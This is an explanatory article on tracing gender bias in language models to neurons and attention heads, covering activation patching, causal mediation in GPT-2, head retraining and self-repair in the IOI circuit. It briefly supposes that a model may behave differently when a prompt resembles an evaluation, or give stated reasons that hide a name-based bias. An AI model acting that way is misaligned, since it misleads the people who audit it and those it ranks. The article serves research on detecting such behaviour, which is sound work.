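# Tracing hidden bias in language models to neurons and attention heads, and why benchmarks miss it

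## Neurons, attention heads and how a decision is credited to them

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn from large collections of human writing and pick up social biases along with grammar and facts. A model may give "she" a higher probability than "he" after a mention of a nurse, or rank the same job application lower under a different name. Developers usually look for such tendencies with a bias benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. A benchmark records only outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models may give identical answers on a test even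 though one relies on sound features of the input and the other on shortcuts that fail once the inputs change.

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers differ on how much the term covers. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply it to any work that seeks to describe a model's internals. Barez and colleagues also require an intervention, in which the researcher changes something inside the model and observes the output. The stricter definition suits the study of bias, because saying that a certain neuron produces a biased decision is a causal claim.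 Researchers also use these methods to search for undisclosed preferences or objectives, which matter more for safety than for fairness.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model continues the prompt "The nurse said that" with "she" and not "he". The model first splits the text into tokens, here one per word, and looks up a stored list of numbers, called a vector, for each. Every token then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

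The model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and neither overwrites the running vector h. They compute something from it and add the result:

h′ = h + the outputs of the layer's attention heads

h″ = h′ + the output of the layer's MLP block

After the last layer, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything the heads and MLP blocks have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it.

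Only attention heads move information from one token to another. Without them, the prediction after "that" could depend only on the word "that", so "nurse" could not influence the pronoun. A head at the position of "that" multiplies the residual stream there by a learned matrix to obtain a query. It uses two more learned matrices to compute a key and a value for "that" and for each earlier token. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is a relevance score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "that". If "nurse" has a large weight, the stream at "that" now holds some of the information from the stream at "nurse". The head can copy only part of that information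 because it works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's queries and keys determine where it copies from, that its value and output matrices determine what it copies, and that the two operations are separable. A head could put nearly all its attention weight on "nurse" and copy something unrelated to gender, such as the fact that the word is a noun, so attention weights alone cannot show whether it copies gender information. Their analysis covered models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they call the lack of progress on MLP blocks a major weakness of the work.

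An MLP block acts on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and in the original design neuron number i computes

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h′ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of learned input weights, bᵢ is a learned constant and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The output aᵢ is a single number for each token. The block multiplies that number by a second learned vector, vᵢ, and adds the product to the residual stream. So wᵢ fixes which patterns the neuron responds to, and vᵢ fixes what it contributes when it responds. A classic MLP block has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

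Many current models use a gated version. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has one called SwiGLU, in which every neuron has two lists of input weights:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · h′) × (uᵢ · h′), with SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

SiLU is close to zero when x is strongly negative and close to x when x is large. The first factor therefore acts as a gate that opens or closes the neuron, while the second sets the size and sign of the output. A ReLU neuron can only add its vector vᵢ or add nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it. Two texts that both drive a gated neuron to an extreme value may therefore push the model's answer in opposite directions, and a description of the neuron that ignores the sign will not distinguish them.

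The model multiplies the last token's final residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A convenient measure for a choice between two words is the logit difference, here the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". At 0 the two words are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 2.7.

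Because the final stream is a sum, the logit difference can also be split into a sum. If d is the unembedding vector of "she" minus that of "he", neuron i in any layer contributes aᵢ × (vᵢ · d) directly to the decision. Transformers also rescale the stream before each step, but Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input this mostly amounts to a common factor. The calculation takes little compute, but it measures only direct contributions to the output. A neuron in an early layer may contribute almost nothing directly and still matter a great deal, because later heads and neurons use its output.

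### From correlation to cause

Suppose a neuron's output is high whenever the prompt mentions a nurse, and the model favours "she" on the same prompts. The neuron correlates with the biased output but may have no part in producing it. The word "nurse" drives both the neuron and the pronoun, and the vector that the neuron adds may lie in a direction that no later component uses. Probes have the same problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as gender, from a model's activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input). A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only once someone has intervened on the directions that the probe found.

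The simplest intervention is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and checking whether the behaviour changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) slightly prefers the average, since zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a neuron or a head. Both versions are imprecise, because they can destroy several kinds of information. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" conveys that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location, and an ablation may disturb the answer by removing any of these. Ablation also tends to push the network further from its ordinary states than patching does. In addition, some models have backup heads that compensate when the usual head is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the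 loss, so an experimenter who looked only at the final output would see less than a third of the head's usual contribution.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, describes three passes through the model: one on each of two prompts, and a third on the second prompt with one activation from the first pasted in. The choice of prompts determines what the test isolates. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model keeps track of the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" isolates the parts that determine which attribute the model retrieves.

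In this invented example, a researcher patches a single attention head by taking its output from the run on "nurse" and inserting it into the run on "engineer".

| Run | Prompt | Source of the head's output | Logit of "she" minus logit of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The nurse said that | its own run | 3.0 |
| Altered | The engineer said that | its own run | −1.0 |
| Patched | The engineer said that | the clean run | 1.0 |

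The change of prompt moved the logit difference by 4 points, from 3.0 to −1.0. The patch brought back 2 of them:

(1.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

The head thus restores 50% of the effect, which in this case is enough to reverse the decision. On the altered prompt, "he" is about 2.7 times as probable as "she", and the patch reverses that ratio. The percentage also depends on the metric. If the researcher had measured the probability of "she" as a share of the two pronouns' combined probability, the three runs would have given roughly 95%, 27% and 73%, and the same patch would have restored 68% of the effect.

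Percentages for different components need not add up to 100%, so a component credited with 50% does not necessarily leave the other half to be found elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two small hypothetical circuits. (A circuit is a set of components, with the paths or "edges" between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.) If the output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still altered, while damaging either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and damaging only one has no effect. Pasting clean activations into an altered run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, pasting altered activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. *PatchLens* presents an unchanged output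 as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That does not follow, because in the circuit that needs both components, restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged even though A carries relevant information. Barez and colleagues add that the ratio behind these percentages can fall below 0 or rise well above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same output before any patching.

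Patching also finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. When the prompts name Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as the leader of some country, the method finds the components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country. Similarly, patching between the nurse and engineer prompts cannot show what makes a pronoun a likely next word. Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that a patching result does not show how the model behaves outside the prompts that produced it. A head that restores half the effect of an occupation may have no influence on how the model treats a name on a CV, which has to be tested separately.

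Researchers patch every layer, position and head in turn. They can also patch single neurons, or patch one edge so that the change reaches only one later component. This is slow on large models, so researchers can use attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the results from gradients.

### Features, superposition and steering

Heads and neurons are the parts that engineers built into the network, and they don't necessarily match the concepts it has learned. Much of the literature works with another unit, the feature. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations. For the word "dog", a feature might be "animal" or "has four legs". Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected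 with it. In the simplest case the structure is a direction φ, and the product φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present in the vector h. A single neuron that tracked one concept would be a special case in which the direction coincides with one axis.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's output affect behaviour associated with each concept. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads can be polysemantic too. This complicates work on bias. If one neuron responded to both women's names and legal citations, switching it off could improve a bias score but damage the model's handling of legal texts. Researchers disagree about how many neurons in current models have a single function that people can identify.

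Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which would explain why polysemantic neurons exist. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are all exactly at right angles, but for far more that are nearly so. If only a few features are present in any given text, the overlaps cause little interference, so the network can represent many features this way. Each feature would then be spread across many neurons, and each neuron would help represent many features. The existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove that superposition causes them. Barez and colleagues mention a result in which they appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

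A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such overlapping features apart. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, often several times the length of h, and a decoder rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term punishes errors in the reconstruction. The second punishes the total size of the entries in z, with λ setting how heavily, so that most entries are zero for any given token. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction in the original space, and researchers name it by collecting the texts on which it is most active. The reconstruction loses something. When a team inserted a dictionary of 16 million such entries into GPT-4, Sharkey and colleagues report, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model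 trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing effort. The entries also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder, so a concept that matters in deployment may be missing from the list.

Once a researcher has a direction, from a sparse autoencoder, a probe or some other method, it is possible to add it to the residual stream or remove it while the model runs. This is steering:

h → h + αφ

with α setting the strength, and a negative α pushing the other way. If adding a "female" direction to the stream makes "she" more probable, the direction has a causal effect. It does not follow that the model relied on this direction when it chose the pronoun unaided. Barez and colleagues make the same reservation about a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests: it works, but the model may represent refusal in other places and other forms. They rate the discovery that an intervention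 changes a behaviour as a much weaker claim than the identification of the mechanism behind it.

### Three meanings of "hidden bias"

Writers use "hidden bias" for three situations that require different evidence. For example, a company might use a language model to rank job applications.

A model may score well on a bias benchmark, giving even-handed answers to direct questions about men and women, and still rank an application lower when only the name at the top changes. The benchmark may miss this bias because it tests the wrong situation, because the model learned the benchmark's questions during training, or because the model behaves differently when a prompt resembles an evaluation.

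The bias may also exist only as an association inside the model. For example, a probe may read a gender from the activations at the word "nurse", yet ablating the direction it found leaves every ranking unchanged. The probe's result then describes how the model stores information. It is hard to prove that such an association has no effect, because an ablation or patching result applies only to the prompts tested.

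A model may rank an application near the bottom and explain that the candidate lacks relevant experience, but rank the same application near the top under another name. The stated reasons then leave out the bias. Comparing the answers to the two prompts is enough to expose it, without access to the model's internals. Internal analysis can also show how the name affected the ranking, which may help judge whether the same thing will happen with other names and jobs.

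Only the bias that a test misses and the bias that the stated reasons leave out are failures of behaviour, since in both the model ranks an applicant differently because of a name. An association without effect on the ranking may be worth watching, because a new prompt or further training could make it affect the ranking, but a paper that reports one has not yet shown that the model treats anyone unfairly.

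## Gender bias in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a family of English language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by present standards. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used these models to test a method that attributes part of a biased prediction to a single attention head or neuron. Other researchers had already switched neurons on and off to see what changed, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of causal methods.

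Causal mediation analysis comes from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug may act on a disease and also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator, because part of the drug's effect on the disease passes through it. Vig and colleagues treat a change in the prompt's wording as the drug, an attention head or neuron as the aspirin, and the model's prediction as the patient's recovery. Researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with one thing changed, so they can calculate the effects for each individual prompt, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

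### Total, direct and indirect effects

A typical prompt is "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues measure the bias on a prompt u as a ratio:

y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun | u) / P(stereotypical pronoun | u)

For the nurse, this is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For a doctor it is the reverse. A value of 1 means that the model has no preference, and a value below 1 means that it favours the stereotype. The researchers then replace the profession with a word whose gender is part of its meaning and goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The total effect (TE) is the proportional change in the ratio:

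TE = y(swapped prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

To find out how much of this passes through a component z, they run the original prompt again and give z the value it had on the swapped prompt. The result is the natural indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = y(original prompt, z from the swapped run) / y(original prompt) − 1

For the natural direct effect (NDE) they change the word and hold z at its original value:

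NDE = y(swapped prompt, z from the original run) / y(original prompt) − 1

Both effects are averages over all prompts. The indirect effect is activation patching with a ratio as the metric, and it tests whether changing one component is enough to shift the pronoun prediction. The direct effect measures how much the prediction still shifts when the prompt changes but that component is held at its original value.

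The following numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Source of one head's value | "he"/"she" ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | its own run | 0.25 | |
| The man said that | its own run | 10 | total: 10 / 0.25 − 1 = 39 |
| The nurse said that | the run on "man" | 0.5 | indirect: 0.5 / 0.25 − 1 = 1 |
| The man said that | the run on "nurse" | 5 | direct: 5 / 0.25 − 1 = 19 |

The head doubles the ratio, and the model is still twice as likely to predict "she" as "he". The head's share of the total effect again depends on the metric: less than 3% on the ratio (1 / 39), but about 19% in logits (ln 2 / ln 40). The effects in the table also don't sum to the total, since 19 + 1 is only about half of 39, even though the head changes the ratio by a factor of two in both runs. Proportional effects are therefore useful for ranking components but unreliable as shares of a whole.

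In a real example from Vig and colleagues, the model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect was about 92.6.

### Where the effect was concentrated

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2, ranging from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. They also tested an untrained copy of the small version as a control. They used different prompts to study neurons than to study attention heads.

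They tested neurons on 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse was fired because", made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a token's running vector after a given layer, not a hidden unit of an MLP block, and they count the initial word embedding (the stored vector for the token) as layer 0. They replaced these coordinates only at the profession word. In GPT-2 small, replacing 4% of the coordinates had as large an effect as replacing all of them, and 57% of that group came from the embedding and the first layer.

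Part of this result follows from the design. The two prompts differ only in the profession, so replacing the entire embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word and must produce the full effect. GPT-2 small has 12 layers plus the embedding, so the embedding makes up one thirteenth of the coordinates, or just under 8%. The experiment shows that about half that many coordinates are enough.

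The study also describes the neurons as synergistic. In GPT-2 small, the effects of the individual coordinates add up to 4.0, while replacing all of them together has an effect of 112.3. Because effects are measured on a ratio scale, a gap this large could arise without any interaction between neurons. If 100 coordinates each independently raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would add up to 5, but their joint effect would be 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130.

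To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues adapted sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, two benchmarks for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer, so the probabilities the model gives them indicate which person it links to "she". The swap changes "she" to "he". The researchers then replaced only a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, so the results concern only where a head copies information from, not what it copies.

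Changing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, which partly explains why so few could match the whole set. On one example, a head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, a second head in that layer attended to the words after that candidate, and a head in layer 4 attended to the other person. In four versions of GPT-2, from distilled to large, 6% to 8% of heads were enough on WinoBias and 4% to 5% on Winogender. In the untrained model, the effect was not concentrated in a small share of heads.

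The total effects for the different sizes were:

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters (millions) | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

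Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. Results on the two benchmarks mostly support this, although the effect levels off on Winogender. On the profession prompts, the effect shows no steady trend with model size but is much larger in the XL version.

The benchmark columns are also the better measure of bias. If a model ignored stereotypes, changing "she" to "he" in the sentence about the nurse and the farmer should make no difference, and the total effect would be 0. On the profession prompts, a model without stereotypes could still have a large total effect. Suppose it gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", but reached a ratio of 13.1 after "man", where "he" is correct. Its total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1. The effect on these prompts therefore mixes bias with ordinary knowledge of what "man" means, and a neuron that carries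 the effect may carry either. Comparing the model with an untrained one doesn't separate the two, because the untrained model has learned neither.

### A known bias, explained

The researchers began with a bias they expected to find. They checked every template with "woman" and "man" to make sure the model chose the matching pronoun. The professions came with crowdsourced ratings of how stereotypically male or female they were. The main results on WinoBias and Winogender exclude every example with a negative total effect and the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects, which leaves 87 of 160 WinoBias examples for GPT-2 small. Without this filter, the small model's total effect on WinoBias falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. The effect still rises with model size, from 0.01 in the distilled version to 0.66 in the XL version.

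An ordinary benchmark would have shown the bias, and two of the three datasets were adapted from benchmarks. Anyone who can read the model's output probabilities can calculate the ratio y and the total effect. Only the direct and indirect effects require access to the model's internals. These two effects explain how a known bias reaches the output, but they can't reveal a bias that nobody has written prompts for.

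Vig and colleagues presented a shorter version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which published the referees' reports alongside it. One referee complained that the paper did not define bias or connect the measured effect to the term (NeurIPS reviews, 2020). Another pointed out that the experiments varied only the nouns, although verbs such as "cry" can also carry stereotypes, and doubted that the effect would remain concentrated in a few components in more complex sentences. Vig and colleagues concede in the published paper that a limited set of constructed templates cannot cover all gender bias in a language, and that the findings may not apply to languages other than English.

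When the researchers replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect was spread across all layers instead of concentrated in the bottom ones. They take this as a sign that the models have no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference, though "they" may also refer to a group, which makes the test harder to interpret. Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a small number of influential heads. In BERT and its relatives, which fill in masked words, the result depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. None of the other models showed the steep drop in neuron effects that GPT-2 showed after its embedding layer. The finding that a few heads matter therefore held up better than any specific account of where the bias is located.

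### Retraining only the located heads

If certain heads produce the bias, changing them should reduce it. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) tests this on GPT-2 small. It tests the heads on the profession prompts, which include 299 professions and 5,083 sentences, by replacing each head's output at the last token, where the model predicts the pronoun. The invented example above uses the same intervention.

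They compared three ways of choosing the heads. Causal mediation analysis scored each head separately, and they kept the ten with the largest indirect effects. This is quick but ignores the possibility that heads depend on one another. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) goes through the edges between components and deletes those whose removal barely changes the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities. It yields a whole circuit, the kind of result that later studies of newer models aim for, but takes far more computation. The third method, DiffMask+, was their own. It learns a weight m between 0 and 1 for every head and mixes the head's two outputs accordingly:

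h′ = (1 − m) · h + m · h̃

Here h is the head's output on the original prompt and h̃ is its output on the swapped one. Training adjusts the weights of all 144 heads together. It favours weights that reverse the pronoun, and penalises using many heads and any change to the model's other predictions.

Five heads appeared in all three methods' selections. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the methods used the same prompts and swap. DiffMask+ also chose four heads that neither other method chose, possibly because only it penalises side effects.

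Most of the heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets. Working out which of two people a pronoun refers to is a different task from predicting a pronoun after a single profession. But the earlier study also replaced attention weights, while the later one replaced outputs, so it is unclear whether the datasets or the interventions caused the difference.

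Chintam and colleagues then retrained only the selected heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training data were about 26,000 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. For comparison they retrained the whole model, the attention heads of the last four layers, and ten random heads that none of the methods had selected. These are averages over five runs:

| Retrained part | Perplexity | Grammar score | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
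|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Heads from mediation analysis | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 27.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, so lower is better. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the correct sentence. The last three columns give the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version. CrowS-Pairs is a benchmark of paired sentences that covers gender stereotypes beyond occupations. The published results for the heads from ACDC and from mediation analysis are identical in every column, so the experiment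 can't distinguish the two methods.

The strongest evidence for locating the heads first comes from CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 0.50 would mean no overall preference. Selecting heads with DiffMask+ lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.55, and selecting them with mediation analysis lowered it to 0.56. Selecting heads at random did not change it. The improvement also extends to sentences unlike those used to find the heads.

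The ranking is reversed on WinoBias, where the located heads did slightly worse than the random ones and the larger interventions did best. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks measure different forms of bias, which different components may handle. On the profession prompts used to identify the heads, the retrained models still favored the stereotypical pronoun in more than 80% of cases.

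Retraining only the located heads raised perplexity by about 17%, compared with 44% for retraining the whole model. But retraining ten random heads also raised it by 17%, and retraining the last four attention layers raised it by less than 13%. Language ability suffered less because fewer parameters were changed, and knowing which heads to change made no difference. The paper describes the deterioration as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a 17% rise.

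Even a clear success would not prove that the bias arises in the located heads. Chintam and colleagues cite research on factual knowledge in which researchers could edit facts, but causal tracing, a related patching method, did not predict where the edits would work.

### Later work on larger models

Researchers have since applied the approach to models several times the size of GPT-2 XL. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* applies it to LLaMA, an earlier generation of Meta's Llama models, and edits the weights of the component identified as mediating the bias. The paper reports significantly less gender bias on three tasks and no loss of performance on unrelated ones, a better trade-off than Chintam and colleagues obtained by retraining attention heads.

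*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) finds bias neurons mostly in the deepest layers of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, whereas the coordinates that Vig and colleagues singled out lay mostly at the very beginning of GPT-2. The two results don't contradict each other, because the methods differed. Gamboa and colleagues looked at neurons inside the MLP blocks, selected them with a gradient-based method and used different prompts, so their procedure might have pointed to other layers even in GPT-2.

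## The attention heads that complete a name

The studies of gender bias in GPT-2 ranked heads by their effect on a prediction, but gave only a sketchy account of how the heads work together. The best-known detailed account concerns a grammatical task unrelated to bias. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56 over all the sentences.

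The model can get the right answer by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes, carry out this procedure.

### From two Johns to one Mary

The model first has to detect that "John" has occurred before. Three "duplicate token" heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position into the residual stream. Four "induction" heads, also acting at the second "John", get the same information indirectly. Two "previous token" heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". The induction heads match the second "John" to that copy, attend to "went" and so signal where the first "John" stood.

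Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John" and write into the queries of three "name mover" heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John". The name movers copy to the output whichever name they attend to. Their attention weight on the right name averages 0.59.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by pasting in these heads' outputs from prompts in which they had changed only one or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

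2.31 × p + 0.99 × t

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other name's position, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name itself. When both pointed to "Mary", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16 and the model preferred "John".

Two "negative name mover" heads attend to names but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from confident mistakes. The remaining eight are "backup name mover" heads, which copy little until someone disables the name movers.

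### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching could not have established these links. It changes a head's output for every later component, so the result mixes the head's own contribution with the reactions of later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which tests one connection between a sending head and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream. The method takes four runs:

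1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every head's output.
2. Do the same with three unrelated names in the sentence, so that no name occurs twice.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the second run. Hold all other heads at their values from the first run, and record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the original prompt once more and change only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

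If the logit difference drops in the last run, the connection matters. The third run recomputes the MLP blocks, so a "direct" connection can pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found the name movers and negative name movers by path patching to the final residual stream, the S-inhibition heads by patching to the name movers' queries, and the duplicate token and induction heads by patching to the S-inhibition heads' values. Path patching shows how heads are connected but not what they do, so each class needed further tests. To check that name movers copy names, for example, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's value and output matrices and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an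 average head.

### What 87% faithfulness means

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They did the same for the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the original 3.56, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness of 87%. They left all the MLP blocks running in this test. When they disabled every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads don't perform the task alone.

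A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. It is closer than the 26-head circuit even though it omits heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F:

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

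The gap should be small for every choice of K. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only a small gap, but a search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Either the model has other ways to perform the task, or the circuit omits something that matters once certain heads are removed.

### When other heads compensate

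Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backup heads' response caused part of the recovery.

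Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3. Ablation then measures less than half of the head's direct contribution. It also understates the role of backup heads, because removing one while the name movers still work changes little.

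*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to the two negative name movers rather than the backup heads. Negative name movers lower the logits of names that the model is about to predict. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less. Backup heads instead attend more to the correct name and raise its logit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on when a component fails. Instead of deleting a component, they moved its output in steps from its value on one prompt towards its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution E of a later component:

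E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 at the midpoint between the two values and −1 after a full swap. As λ falls, a dormant backup's contribution would stay flat and then rise. Most of the components they tested instead followed an approximately straight line, usually with a negative slope γ, so their contribution grew steadily as the first component's signal weakened. Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false questions put to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach fitted a straight line, all with negative slopes. The measurements by Gong and colleagues are compatible with this view, since the backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed a name mover. On either account, the drop after an ablation is a poor measure of a head's importance.

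For a bias audit, this means a head can matter even if removing it changes little. Suppose an auditor removes each head of a CV-ranking model in turn and lists the heads whose removal changes how much the applicant's name affects the ranking. A head that carries the applicant's gender may be left off the list because later heads compensate for its removal, and those later heads may be left off too. If a developer then disables only the listed heads, the bias may survive. The IOI experiments don't show that bias works this way in any particular model, but they show that an auditor can't rule it out by removing heads one at a time.

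An auditor can measure direct effects with path patching, which holds other heads fixed, or remove heads in groups. Gong and colleagues propose removing a known group first and then ranking the remaining heads by how much their effect grows. Their ranking placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Their method requires the auditor to know which heads to remove first. Wang and colleagues had already identified these heads in the IOI circuit.

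### The same heads elsewhere

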